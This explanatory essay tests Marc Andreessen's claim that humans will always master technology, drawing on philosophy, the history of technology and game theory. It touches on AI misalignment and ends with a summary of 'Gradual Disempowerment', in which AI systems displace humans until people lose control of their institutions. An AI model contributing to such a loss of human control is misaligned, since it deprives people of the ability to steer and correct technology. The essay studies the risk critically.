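# Whether humans remain masters of technology, and whether a "victim mentality" toward it is self-defeating

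## What Andreessen claimed, and what it means to master a technology

Mastery of technology is people's ability to decide what their technology does and to change or stop it. Philosophers and historians have long disagreed about how much of this ability people have. Some hold that tools do what their makers and users want, while others hold that technical development follows its own course and that people adapt to it more than they direct it. The disagreement now matters in practice because artificial intelligence (AI) systems carry out long tasks with little supervision.

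In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023), the American investor Marc Andreessen wrote that people "are, have been, and will always be the masters of technology". He added that a "victim mentality" toward technology is "both unnecessary and self-defeating".

### Andreessen and his firm

Andreessen helped create Mosaic, one of the first web browsers, in 1993, and later founded the browser company Netscape. In 2009 he and Ben Horowitz started Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that buys stakes in young companies. AI was already a large part of its business when he wrote the manifesto. TIME reported that the firm backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least ten more in 2023. Its AI investments included OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

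The firm's financial stake in technology has since grown. Horowitz (2026), in *Why Are We Here?*, announced that it had raised over $15 billion, which he put at more than 18% of all venture capital allocated in the United States in 2025. He named AI and cryptocurrency as "the key architectures of the future". Stanciuc (2026), in *a16z has raised $1.1bn to invest in the physical layer of AI*, reported that the firm closed a further $1.1 billion fund in August 2026 for AI hardware, from chips to data centres. Days later, the firm brought its largest fund to $8.5 billion. George and Raghuram (2026), in *Expanding the a16z Growth Fund and Platform*, gave companies' adoption of AI as their first reason for the expansion and saw "no upper bound" on demand for AI.

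Andreessen therefore gains if the public believes that technology is safely under human control. This is a reason to look for evidence beyond his word, though the belief may still be true. The passage offers little such evidence.

### The passage in its place

The manifesto appeared on 16 October 2023 on the firm's website and on Andreessen's Substack. Axios, in *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause*, put its length at 5,221 words. Many of the manifesto's paragraphs begin with "We believe". Its broad position is techno-optimism, the view that technology is the main source of human progress and can solve the problems it creates.

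The lines on mastery come in a part headed "Becoming Technological Supermen". Just before them, Andreessen praises adventure and "conquering dragons", then adapts a sentence from the Futurist manifesto that the Italian poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti published in 1909. Marinetti wanted poetry to be a violent assault on unknown forces, and Andreessen replaces poetry with technology. The sentence about masters follows. Andreessen then calls victim mentality "a curse in every domain of life" and writes, "We are not victims, we are conquerors." In the next paragraph, he writes that people are not primitives who cower at lightning: "We are the apex predator; the lightning works for us."

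Most of these lines concern the power over nature that people gain through technology, not power over technology itself. Lightning "works for us" through generators and cables, and Andreessen takes for granted that these work for us too. He did have in mind the fear that technology might turn against people. Hagy (2023), in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' says the myth of Frankenstein, Oppenheimer*, linked the passage to Andreessen's earlier complaint that people have nightmares about Frankenstein and the Terminator, two stories in which a creation turns on its makers. But his answer to the fear is an assertion, which he repeats when he borrows the philosopher Nick Land's phrase "techno-capital machine" for the union of technology and markets: "All the machines work for us."

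### Five claims in two sentences

Andreessen's two sentences contain five claims: that people have been the masters of technology, that they are its masters now, that they always will be, that a victim mentality toward technology is unnecessary, and that such a mentality is self-defeating. Each could be true even if the other four were false.

The claims about past, present and future mastery can be true or false independently. A country might control all its machines for centuries and then lose control by building one that it cannot switch off, though its past mastery was real. Or people might have had little control over technology during the industrial age and only now be learning to govern what they build, in which case the claim about the past would be false and the claim about the present true. The claim about the future is by far the boldest, because "always" covers technologies that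 nobody has invented yet.

A victim mentality is a settled habit of seeing oneself as harmed by forces one cannot affect. Whether it is unnecessary depends on more than whether humans control technology. If technology ran its own course and happened to leave everyone better off, people would not be its masters, but nobody would have grounds to feel like a victim. Humanity as a whole might also direct its technology very well while one city council repeatedly builds motorways through its poorest districts, over every objection. The residents there would have good grounds to see themselves as harmed and powerless, even though humans had made the decision.

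"Self-defeating" describes a belief's effect on the person who holds it, whether or not the belief is true. The residents might be right about the council and still make their lives worse by dwelling on it. A mistaken belief can also be harmless, as when someone is convinced that phone companies run their life, grumbles about it, and lives exactly as before.

The two claims need different evidence. History, engineering and politics can help show whether people are masters of technology, and psychology can help show how doubting their mastery affects them. A finding that despair harms people would not show that they control technology.

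### Operator control and collective steering

The word "masters" covers two abilities, and one often exists without the other. *Operator control* is the ability of whoever runs a device or system to direct it, correct it and switch it off. *Collective steering* is the ability of a society, or humanity, to choose which technologies to build, how fast and for what use.

A driver has nearly complete operator control of a car and can steer it, stop it and switch it off. But the same driver may live in a city where the shops are on a ring road, the office has a car park but no bus stop, and children cannot safely walk to school. No driver chose this layout. It resulted from many smaller decisions by planners, carmakers, developers and buyers, and residents cannot stop needing a car unless they move away.

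Fireworks are the reverse case. Nobody can call back a rocket once the fuse has burned down, so operator control ends within seconds. A town can still ban fireworks, or allow them on only one night of the year.

Andreessen's claim is easy to accept if it means that operators control familiar machines. The claim that people collectively steer technology is far more ambitious, and no amount of evidence that operators can control their machines would establish it.

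Only collective steering is in serious dispute for cars, but AI also puts operator control in doubt. Three terms recur in the argument about it. An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes actions, such as running programs, to pursue a task over many steps with little supervision. *Misalignment* is when an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. *Superintelligence* is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

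Andreessen writes in the manifesto that people are "poised for an intelligence takeoff". In June 2026 he said on Joe Rogan's podcast that about three months earlier AI had passed the level of artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level ability across the board, as Hale (2026) reported in *'We crossed that about 3 months ago'*. His claim that humans "will always be" the masters of technology therefore has to hold for machines that he says already match people, and for their successors.

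### Which people, and can they change their minds?

Andreessen uses "we" in the manifesto to mean sometimes techno-optimists and sometimes the human species. The difference matters because humans as a species can be masters of a technology even when most people are not, for example if a few hundred people decide what it does and billions live with the result.

Andreessen would leave most such decisions to markets, where the people who make and buy a product know the most about it. He distrusts planners and credentialed experts. He also lists "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management" among the names of a "demoralization campaign" against technology. Many people would consider these practices ordinary ways of controlling technology. Axios pointed out that his own firm has a written code of ethics and that Meta, on whose board he sat, employed a large trust-and-safety workforce.

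The firm's partners also try to steer technology through politics, rather than leave its direction to buyers and sellers alone. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policies the chief threat to technology start-ups. Horowitz wrote in 2026 that the fate of new technology in the United States "rests partly on our shoulders", and that the country would probably lose its lead if the firm failed to push policy "in the right direction". The firm helped to launch a $100 million super PAC, a political committee that may spend without limit on elections, according to *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, 2026), a hostile survey of the firm's investments. The super PACs that the firm and OpenAI back aim to block state rules on AI and punish the lawmakers who promote them, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan,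 2026). By late October these groups were changing tactics in the face of a backlash from both parties, as Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

Both sides in that fight act as though people can steer technology collectively, or they would not spend money and cast votes to influence it. But the word "we" obscures that they are fighting over who gets to steer it.

The word "masters" also leaves out whether a decision can be reversed. A driver can correct a wrong turning in five minutes, but a city that has torn up its tram lines and spread its suburbs along motorways may need decades to undo the choice, if it can afford to. Mastery includes the ability to change or stop a technology, so people can lose it by exercising it in a decision they cannot reverse.

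In 1973 President Nixon called for 1,000 nuclear plants by the year 2000. The country did not build them, but "we can now, anytime we decide we want to", Andreessen writes. On his account, the choice has stayed open for half a century. He insists elsewhere that delay also has victims, and that people whom AI could have saved will die if its development is slowed. Adopting AI later would not undo those deaths. Still, a society that delays a technology can usually adopt it later. Once it has gone ahead, it can turn back only if it is still able to withdraw what it built.

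The same test applies to a concession Andreessen makes late in the manifesto. Critics complain that technology takes choices away from people because machines make decisions for them. He calls this "undoubtedly true" and replies that material abundance gives people more than enough freedom in return. This may well be a good trade, but it leaves people masters only where they can take the decisions back, and wealth does not by itself let anyone overrule a machine. If a bank's software rejects a loan applicant, that applicant may be far richer than their grandparents were and still find nobody at the bank who can change the decision.

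### Pessimism, fatalism and victim mentality

Andreessen complains near the start of the manifesto that people today are told to be pessimistic about technology, and to be "angry, bitter, and resentful" about it. By the end, he describes his critics as resentful people captured by bad ideas. This treats several states of mind as one, though they can occur separately.

*Pessimism* is the expectation of a bad outcome, but a pessimist can still believe that something can be done about it. *Fatalism* is the belief that the outcome will be the same whatever one does. When a council proposes a motorway, a pessimist may expect to lose but still go to every hearing. A fatalist stays at home, whether or not they want the road. Someone with a victim mentality sees the motorway as another harm done to them by people they can't influence, like their last employer and landlord.

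That last attitude is a habit, not a single grievance. *Transcending the Victim Mentality*, an advice article from the business school publication INSEAD Knowledge, says that it is normal to feel victimised for a while and that the feeling becomes a constant part of life only for some people. Residents who lose their homes to the motorway and say so are describing what happened to them. The article also says that people prone to such feelings tend to be pessimistic about life. Even if that is right, we can't infer from someone's pessimism that they have a victim mentality.

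Andreessen's list of demoralising ideas invites readers to infer fatalism from pessimism. It begins with "existential risk", the study of dangers that could destroy humanity or its prospects. A researcher who thinks AI may well cause such a disaster and spends a career trying to prevent it is a pessimist, but not a fatalist.

Optimism can also be fatalistic, because if people will remain the masters of technology whatever they do, nobody has to do anything to bring that about. Andreessen does not want this conclusion. Near the end he quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that the future is "open, not predetermined" and that everyone is responsible for what it holds. But if the future is open, people could lose control of something they have made. Andreessen's claim that people "will always be" the masters of technology is therefore consistent with Deutsch's view only if it means that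 they will stay in charge provided they do what that requires.

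## The case that people direct their technology

The general case that people direct their technology is that tools have only the purposes people give them, that people can solve the problems tools create, and that users decide which designs survive. Andreessen uses all three arguments, though others have worked them out more carefully.

### Tools have no ends of their own

Aristotle distinguished things that exist by nature from things that people make. An acorn contains the source of its own growth and becomes an oak unless something prevents it, but a bed has no such source. In the *Physics* he repeats an example from the Athenian thinker Antiphon about a buried wooden bed. If the rotting wood sends up a shoot, it grows into a tree, not a second bed, because the wood has a nature while the bed has only the purpose that a carpenter gave it.

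Evan Zimmerman (2026) applies this distinction to modern technology in an essay for *Palladium*, a magazine about governance and society. Zimmerman founded a venture capital firm and co-founded a start-up that is building an AI tool for intellectual property, so he has a stake in the answer, as Andreessen does. He argues that a made thing has no internal logic that sets its ends, so whatever purpose a technology serves comes from people, and that people can always make something else. If people become cogs in the machine, he writes, "we can build cogs to replace ourselves or build a new machine".

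The second premise lets him accept that inventions depend on earlier inventions, that an early choice between two of them can set a civilisation's direction, and that people rarely leave a technology unused. He even accepts that new technology will change people in ways they cannot anticipate, and that the technology's character will determine those changes. In his view, people control what they build next even though they have little control over what a technology does to them.

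People still have a kind of mastery if they can replace an old machine with a new one. Anyone who dislikes a hammer can buy another. The light bulb, Zimmerman's own example, is harder to replace because inventors developed it together with the electric utility and many of the first household appliances. People would have to act together to replace that whole system, as they would to remove a city's motorways.

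Zimmerman also finds the fear of runaway inventions in myths from Greece to Micronesia, and he prefers many of the old stories to *Frankenstein*. The golem of Jewish legend escapes human control, but it also protects the Jews of Prague, and people can stop it. The story is reassuring because they can, and anyone who argues that humans remain masters of technology has to show that the same is true of real machines.

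The premise that tools have no ends also leaves a gap, because a thing without ends of its own does not necessarily serve anyone else's. Nobody directs an avalanche, for example. A machine may also do exactly what its inventor intended and much more. Eli Whitney's cotton gin, built in 1793, separated cotton fibre from seed as he intended, but it also made slave-grown cotton far more profitable. As cotton spread across the American South, the number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly four million in 1860. Zimmerman writes that it is no surprise that slavery ended around the time of mechanical farming, but the gin had helped slavery grow for decades. Humans certainly directed the gin, but the enslaved people who picked the cotton had no say in how it was used.

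Aristotle did not think all tools lack ends. In the *Politics* he imagines shuttles that weave by themselves and remarks that masters would then need no slaves. Zimmerman reads this as a utopian forecast that robots would end slavery, but Aristotle was explaining why masters did need slaves, and he defended slavery as natural. Elsewhere he calls a slave a living tool. Slaves had their own ends, which ancient masters used chains and overseers to suppress. Zimmerman's premise that tools lack ends therefore holds only for lifeless tools, and people disagree about whether advanced AI is one.

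### Problems are soluble

A new machine can help only if somebody can work out how to build it. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that any physical change people might want, such as curing a disease or cooling a planet, is either forbidden by the laws of nature or achievable in principle with the right knowledge. He reasons that if no amount of knowledge could bring about a change, it would be a permanent and universal fact that the change never happens. Such a fact would itself be a law of nature, so the change would be forbidden after all.

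Deutsch also argues that anyone who can invent and criticise explanations can come to understand anything that can be understood. On this view, no problem is beyond people for good unless the laws of physics make it so, and this includes the problems that technology causes. He offers two mottoes to carve in stone, that problems are inevitable and that problems are soluble.

The claim about minds is the less certain of the two. No law of physics forbids algebra, yet a dog will never learn it, and humans may likewise have blind spots they cannot detect. Deutsch thinks the ability to explain is all or nothing, which would rule out such blind spots, but it is hard to see how anyone could test this.

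Andreessen similarly claims in the manifesto that more technology can solve any material problem, "whether created by nature or by technology". He supports this with a list of problems and the inventions that people made in response. They responded to starvation with the Green Revolution, the high-yield crops and farming methods that multiplied harvests in the mid-twentieth century. They responded to darkness with electric lighting, cold with indoor heating, heat with air conditioning, isolation with the Internet and pandemics with vaccines. He lists poverty last and writes about it in the present tense, because people still have that problem.

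These are great achievements. But Andreessen doesn't present any of the problems on his list as caused by technology, and problems of that kind matter most to whether people are its masters. Air conditioning, which is on the list, would have been a good example. Its refrigerants damaged the ozone layer, and industry replaced them. But industry did so under an international treaty, so the solution took collective direction as well as chemistry.

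Even if every problem can be solved, people may not solve it in time. In January 2020 scientists designed a Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence. British and American regulators authorised the first vaccines that December, after trials that were faster than any before. By then the disease had killed about 1.5 million people on official counts. This was close to a best case, because researchers had already spent decades working on the underlying methods.

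Deutsch's optimism explains failure as a lack of knowledge, but it does not forecast that people will find solutions in time. He describes ancient Athens and Renaissance Florence as societies that began to make open-ended progress and then lost it. He also argues that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, because predicting the content of a discovery would amount to making it. If he is right, nobody can know that people will learn how to control some future technology before they build it, yet Andreessen forecasts this when he says people will "always" be the masters of technology.

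Deutsch has a strong reply to anyone who would therefore stop. Unforeseen dangers will come anyway, from nature if not from technology, and a society that has given up learning will be helpless against them. Zimmerman makes the same point with the example of an asteroid. People cannot keep it from approaching, but they might invent a way to survive it. This is a good reason to keep learning, but a much weaker reason to build a particular machine before anyone knows how to stop it, because a large enough mistake would end the learning too.

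People may also have a solution and not use it. Andreessen told James Pethokoukis, in *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, that millions of people die every year from the smoke of wood and similar fuels that they burn at home. Engineers solved that problem long ago, but modern energy has not reached these households. He also said that the United States could already have a carbon-free electricity grid, and he blamed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which by his account approved no new plant for 40 years. According to his firm's summary of *Beyond P(doom)*, a conversation between Andreessen and Girishankar (2026), he warned that many of the biggest barriers to progress are "not technological but institutional".

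Deutsch could answer that designing better institutions is one more problem that people can solve with the right knowledge. But this is a retreat from Andreessen's claim that more technology will be enough. It also raises the question of who decides. Andreessen told Pethokoukis "We chose not to do that" when discussing the carbon-free grid. Yet in the same interview he complained that officials had held up a SpaceX rocket to protect a species of bird, and that "there was no vote".

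### Users decide which design wins

The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker studied how such choices come about in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984). Using the bicycle as their main example, they argued that a design does not win simply because it is technically the best, since people disagree about what "best" means.

In the 1870s the standard British bicycle was the high-wheeler, or penny-farthing. Its pedals turned the front wheel directly, so a bigger wheel carried the rider farther with each turn. Athletic young men loved it, partly for its speed and partly because riding it took nerve. It was nearly useless to women in long skirts and to older men, and a rider who hit a stone could go head first over the handlebars. Pinch and Bijker conclude that the high-wheeler worked for one group and failed for another, and that no engineering test could have settled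 which group was right.

Manufacturers tried to please the dissatisfied groups with tricycles, high-wheelers with the seat farther back, and low bicycles with a chain to the rear wheel. The low "safety" bicycle won, but by Pinch and Bijker's reckoning this took 19 years, from 1879 to 1898. The air-filled tyre helped. John Boyd Dunlop introduced it in 1888, and its first selling point was reduced vibration. Racing cyclists did not mind vibration and laughed at the tyre until riders who used it began to win races. They then accepted it as a way to go faster. Pinch and Bijker call the end of such a dispute *closure*.

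The general argument is that a young technology allows several workable designs, that different groups judge these by what they want the machine for, and that the design that enough people accept wins. If this is right, people could have had different machines from the ones they have. The bicycle supports the claim that people are masters of technology because they settled its form for reasons of their own. The possibility of a different outcome would not be enough, since a coin toss could also have gone differently.

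Engineering still set limits, because nobody could choose a chain-driven bicycle before metalworkers could make a dependable chain. Nick Clayton, a historian of cycling, also disputed parts of Pinch and Bijker's history in *SCOT: Does It Answer?* (2002).

A bigger difficulty is extending the argument from groups of users to humanity. The bicycle is an unusually easy case because the safety bicycle with air tyres gave almost everyone what they wanted. It was faster for racers and less frightening for everybody else. Often one group gains at another's expense, and its gains may not last. American cyclists campaigned for smooth roads in the 1880s and 1890s, but motorists took those roads over within a generation. The political theorist Langdon Winner objected in 1993 that studies in this style look at the groups that took part in a decision and neglect the people who had no say in it but had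 to live with the result.

The losers in such a case are not masters of the technology, even though humans made the decision. Pinch and Bijker's history is good evidence that people shape technology, but people steer it collectively only if the losers have some way to object and reopen the decision.

Andreessen thinks that markets already give people a say over technology. He told Pethokoukis that what people do is better evidence of their attitude to technology than what critics write, and that the critics use iPhones themselves. But a purchase shows only which of the available options a person prefers. A mother whose daughter is the only one in her class without a phone may buy her one and still wish that none of the children had them. For that, she would need the other parents to agree or the school to make a rule.

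### Andreessen's optimism in 2026

Andreessen has not softened his position since the manifesto. On 1 January 2026 his firm reissued the podcast episode in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discussed the manifesto. According to the firm's account of the interview *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (Malice and Andreessen, 2026), he attributes many common fears about technology to a misunderstanding of how innovation creates opportunity.

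The emphasis on what one person can do is new. On *Lenny's Podcast* in January, Andreessen (2026) said that AI should be "the ultimate lever on the world for a kid with agency", meaning a child who takes the initiative. He said that AI makes people who are good at something very good at it, and makes the best "spectacularly great". His friends who are excellent programmers tell him that they are now ten times as good. He is raising his ten-year-old to use AI in this way.

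If he is right, able people with AI will have far more power over the world. That makes operator control more valuable, but does not show that they will keep it. It also does little for collective steering, because programmers who can each do the work of ten may still build things that their neighbours do not want.

Andreessen also prefers to describe AI as an aid to people rather than a replacement for them. *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026) covers public fears about automation and surveillance, and according to the firm's summary, he thinks the long-term effect will be "overwhelmingly positive". The news site Common Dreams quoted him as telling Rogan that AI would give workers a "universal basic superpower". But he also spoke of "armies" of AI workers that would spread from coding to writing, medicine and law, and said their advantages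 included never getting sick and never filing HR complaints. For a doctor, getting help from AI is a very different prospect from working in a hospital that has an army of AI doctors. He added that AI was making programmers work longer hours.

Still, he predicted on The a16z Show that close to 99% of AI's economic value would go to the people who use it, not to the companies that build it. That value, like the abundance the manifesto promises, would not by itself give them any control.

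Andreessen's account of why AI is arriving now is hard to reconcile with the idea that humanity steers technology. In the January interview he said that American productivity had grown for 50 years at about half its pace between 1940 and 1970, and that many countries face shrinking populations. He concluded that AI and robots will come "precisely when we actually need them", and that the timing has worked out "miraculously well". If society chose its technologies and their pace, good timing would not depend on luck. Andreessen also said that machines will have to do the jobs for which there are no longer enough people. If so, switching them off will be very disruptive, regardless of how well they behave.

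He does see a limit on the pace of change. According to the summary in a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), he thinks both utopians and prophets of doom expect change to come too fast because they overlook "the messy reality of 8 billion people". Slow adoption would give people time to notice and correct mistakes, so this may be the most useful point in his 2026 interviews for anyone who wants humans to stay in charge. But that mess includes the regulation and policy that he told Girishankar were holding progress back. He is well placed to get them changed, because he now advises the US president as a member of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, as CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)* (2026) notes.

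## The case that technology develops beyond anyone's control

*Autonomous technology* is the thesis that technical development as a whole follows its own course, which people serve more than they direct. The thesis does not require machines to have wills. Its defenders can accept that operators control their machines and that groups of users shape designs such as the bicycle, but they deny that people collectively direct technical development through these choices.

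In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a critic of the thesis, distinguishes a strong version from a weak one. In the strong version, technology develops by an internal logic and dictates how society changes. In the weak version, society also influences technology, but technical momentum has more influence. A single society that rejected a technology would refute the strong version, so most of the dispute is about the weak one.

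### Efficiency displaces other aims

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul gave one of the bleakest accounts in *The Technological Society*, which appeared in French in 1954 and in English ten years later. He used *technique* to mean any method that people have reasoned out to get the best result for the least effort, including bookkeeping and advertising as well as assembly lines.

Suppose a workshop can make chairs in two ways, and someone measures how fast each one is. The slower way now looks irrational, and an owner who keeps using it will lose customers to a competitor who uses the faster one. Ellul concluded that people in this position do not really choose, because the measurement determines which method they use. The comparison leaves out beauty, custom and mercy because nobody can measure them in the same units.

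Ellul applied this argument to the police. Officers want to catch criminals, and nearly everyone approves. They catch more if they know more about people's movements and friends, so the most efficient police force watches everybody. A country could reach total surveillance this way without a tyrant planning it.

Iran's powerful surveillance system fits Ellul's account only in part, because the country's rulers had plenty of control over the technology even though protesters had none. *Control and the Dark Side of Technological Progress* (Arnet, 2026) describes how Iran built the system over 15 years with support from Chinese companies. The authorities recently used face recognition and internet blackouts to crush protests, and at least 7,000 people died. Arnet is concerned that governments and large companies hold this power. Ellul's account better fits a peaceful town that adds a few cameras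 after each burglary.

Ellul knew that technique makes people richer. According to Zimmerman's *Palladium* essay, he compared modern people to Esau, who sells his birthright for a meal in the Book of Genesis. Andreessen defends much the same bargain, arguing that abundance makes up for the choices machines take away.

The weak point in Ellul's argument is that efficiency is always measured against a goal, and somebody has to choose the goal. A hospital that counts patients treated per day will adopt different methods from one that counts patients still alive a year later. Ellul could answer that large organisations tend to count whatever is easiest, and they often do, but a hospital's board can change what it counts.

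### The wish for mastery as part of the problem

The German philosopher Martin Heidegger thought that people who set out to master technology misunderstand it. In "The Question Concerning Technology" (1954), he argued that modern technology is essentially a way of seeing, in which everything appears as stock that people can order and use. An old wooden bridge across the Rhine left the river as it was, but a hydroelectric plant turns the river into a supplier of water pressure. Even the Rhine as a beautiful landscape, he wrote, is now something the holiday industry keeps on call for tour groups.

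Heidegger argued that people become stock too. His forester walks the same paths as his grandfather did, but now works at the command of the timber industry, which supplies paper mills, which supply newspapers. Heidegger took the phrase "human resources" as a sign of this change. Andreessen, by contrast, follows the economist Julian Simon in praising people as "the ultimate resource."

Heidegger argues that when people notice the danger of technology, they want to master it, and more urgently as it seems to slip from their control. But wanting technology at their disposal means treating it as one more resource, which is the attitude that caused the danger. For Heidegger, Andreessen's talk of "conquerors" would be an example of that attitude.

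Zimmerman reads Heidegger as saying that the logging industry itself is "never a human handiwork". In Heidegger's essay, that phrase refers to how things appear to people in a given age, which no one decides. Zimmerman also takes hope from the essay's closing quotation, the poet Hölderlin's line about a saving power that grows where danger is, and suggests that the only way to escape the danger may be to go through it. Heidegger himself looked to art and reflection for rescue.

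It is hard to think of evidence against Heidegger's view, because he can treat every attempt to control technology as another symptom of the problem he describes. His essay also gives little help to people deciding whether to dam a river. If they stop the dam from being built, they have collectively controlled the use of technology and left the river as it was. Heidegger gives a reason to doubt that mastery is a worthy aim, but he does not show that people lack it.

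### People adapt their ends to their means

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), Langdon Winner, the critic of the bicycle studies, described a mechanism that is easier to check. In *reverse adaptation*, people adjust their goals to suit the means they already have. A large technical system is expensive and has to be kept in use, so its managers look for tasks it can perform and persuade the public and politicians that these tasks need doing.

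The American space programme after Apollo is a good example. When astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969, NASA had rockets, launch sites and a huge skilled workforce, but no further goal of the same size. Its planners proposed a space station, a reusable shuttle to supply it, and eventually a trip to Mars. In 1972 President Nixon approved only the shuttle. When it first flew, in 1981, the United States had no station for it to supply, and NASA used it for other work, such as launching commercial satellites.

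Winner also argued that we can learn little about a technology's effects from its origins. The 2019 essay *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* illustrates this with the low bridges over the roads from New York City to the beaches of Long Island. The biographer Robert Caro wrote that the planner Robert Moses had them built low to keep out buses and the poor and black passengers who rode them. Later work discredited Caro's account, according to the essay, but a bridge too low for a bus will stop it whatever the builder intended. Once a technology is mature, the essay argues, its consequences are only loosely related to the people who shaped it.

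The essay's other example, the computer, gives more support to the idea of human control. Armies and bureaucracies shaped the early machines, and then hippies and other nonconformists adopted them for their own purposes. Not every change in what people want is reverse adaptation. Nobody could want to telephone a distant friend before telephones existed, and people who came to want it had learned something. Reverse adaptation threatens collective control when the people who run a system also decide what it is for, as NASA's planners largely did.

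### Momentum

The American historian Thomas Hughes took a position between Winner's and that of the sociologists who studied the bicycle. He argued that society can easily shape a technical system while the system is young, but that the system shapes society more as it grows, a process he called *technological momentum*. A mature system has mass, in the form of plants, money and people whose careers depend on their special skills. It also has a direction, because those people look for more work that uses those skills.

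Hughes developed the idea in a 1969 study of the German chemical industry. In 1913 BASF began making ammonia from hydrogen and nitrogen under high pressure. After the First World War its engineers looked for other uses for their costly equipment and rare expertise. They made methanol and then, as part of IG Farben, petrol from coal. The petrol cost far more than imported fuel, so IG Farben needed a protected market. In December 1933 it signed a contract in which the Nazi government guaranteed a price and buyers. Hughes argued that the firm's commitment to the process helped draw it toward the regime.

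None of the engineers who worked on ammonia in 1913 intended this, but momentum did not make it inevitable. The firm's directors considered closing the petrol works and could have done so, at a heavy loss. On Hughes's account, people keep some power to steer a mature system, but that power becomes harder and harder to use.

### A race that neither firm wants

Competition can make that loss too great for anyone to accept alone. Suppose two firms are developing the same powerful technology. Each can either be careful, testing thoroughly before release, or be fast. The numbers are how much each outcome is worth to each firm.

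| | Firm B is careful | Firm B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **Firm A is fast** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If firm B is careful, firm A gets 3 by being careful and 5 by being fast. If B is fast, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by being fast. A therefore does better by going fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both go fast and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither firm has made a mistake, and replacing a greedy chief executive with a kinder one would not change the payoffs. Promises do not help by themselves, because each firm would gain by breaking its promise.

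However, people can change the numbers that produce this result. Suppose a government fines any firm that goes fast. Against a careful rival, a fast firm now gets 5 minus the fine, compared with 3 for being careful. Against a fast rival, it gets 1 minus the fine, compared with 0 for being careful. Any fine above 2 therefore makes care the better choice in both cases. The firms should welcome the law, since each would end up with 3 instead of 1. Such a law is harder to enforce when the firms are in different countries and no single government can fine both.

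Firms that face each other repeatedly may stay careful without a government. Suppose each is careful until the other goes fast, and then goes fast forever. A firm that goes fast first gets 5 instead of 3 in that round, but 1 instead of 3 in every later round. It gains nothing overall if all the later rounds together matter to it at least as much as the present one. This deterrent disappears if the first winner can shut its rival out for good.

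The payoffs can also change if a rushed product might ruin the firm that releases it. Beating a careful rival may then be worth only 2 instead of 5. Each firm would prefer to be careful if it trusted the other to be careful too, so a reliable way to check on each other might be enough to keep both careful. Whether AI companies can slow down depends partly on which of these sets of payoffs they face.

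### The machine Andreessen borrowed

The manifesto itself contains a version of the idea that technology is autonomous. Its closing list of "Patron Saints of Techno-Optimism" includes Nick Land, from whom Andreessen took the phrase "techno-capital machine", and Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine. Neither describes people as masters of technology in Andreessen's sense.

Land writes that commerce and industry "mutually excite each other in a runaway process" (reposted by the blog Obsolete Capitalism, 2017). *Accelerationism* is the school of thought that wants to speed up such processes. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land (2017) predicts that people will be "too slow to deal with it coherently". In Epoch Magazine's account of his view, capitalism reorganises the present toward ends that no person or political body fully controls.

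Land welcomed this. In 1993 he described capitalism as "an invasion from the future", according to Kritik Bakis' *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher*. A year later he wrote, "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future", the line that opens The New World's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*.

Andreessen accepts Land's loop but thinks it leads somewhere good. He writes that the machine is "not anti-human" and may be "the most pro-human thing there is". In the manifesto, he argues that the market will make the machine serve people. Sellers have to offer what buyers want, so the machine serves people for as long as people are the buyers.

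Kelly's view is milder. In *What Technology Wants* (2010), he treats all the world's technology as one connected system, which he calls the *technium*, and argues that it has tendencies of its own. By "wants" he means these tendencies, not conscious desires. Part of his evidence is that inventors often reach the same idea at the same time. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone on 14 February 1876, so telephones would probably have arrived soon even without Bell. In Kelly's view, people have a good deal of control over what kind of telephone system they get but very little over whether telephones arrive.

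Andreessen comes close to both men when he writes about markets and rivalry. He calls the market economy "a form of intelligence", compares it to evolution, and names central planning as an enemy. He writes that societies, like sharks, "grow or die", and that democracies with weak technology will lose to autocratic rivals. A society that has to accelerate or die is hardly choosing its own pace, much like a firm that goes fast because its rival will.

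He also writes that the upward spiral of technology and markets "never ends", yet he calls for "conscious and deliberate propulsion" to keep it going. That call makes sense only if people can slow technology down, which he doesn't want them to do.

In *Marc Andreessen's Mindless Techno-optimism*, the journalist Wright (2024) attacks this advice. By his summary, Andreessen wants regulators to leave technology alone and let it evolve by the laws of nature, expecting the result to be wonderful for everyone. Wright describes himself as fairly pro-technology and sees great benefits in AI, but he wants it to arrive more slowly, with more reflection and guidance. He thinks this will require governments to coordinate.

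Wright also objects to Andreessen's use of history. In an earlier essay, Andreessen dismissed the fear of outsourcing in the 2000s, arguing that by late 2019 the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever. Wright replies that the fear concerned workers in rich countries whose jobs might move to poorer ones. Global gains could not rule out harm to American factory workers, and most economists think many of them were harmed.

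Andreessen could answer that a hands-off policy is itself a choice, and that a society can leave technology to the market and still control it, as long as it keeps the ability to intervene. But his manifesto lists regulators' usual reasons for intervening, such as precaution and risk management, among the bad ideas he wants to defeat.

### Gradual disempowerment

Andreessen's claim that the machine serves people depends on people being its workers and buyers. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) consider what would happen if AI took over those roles. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence in small steps, as AI takes over the work that made institutions depend on people. It could happen without machines rebelling or suddenly becoming much more capable, even if each AI system did exactly what its user asked.

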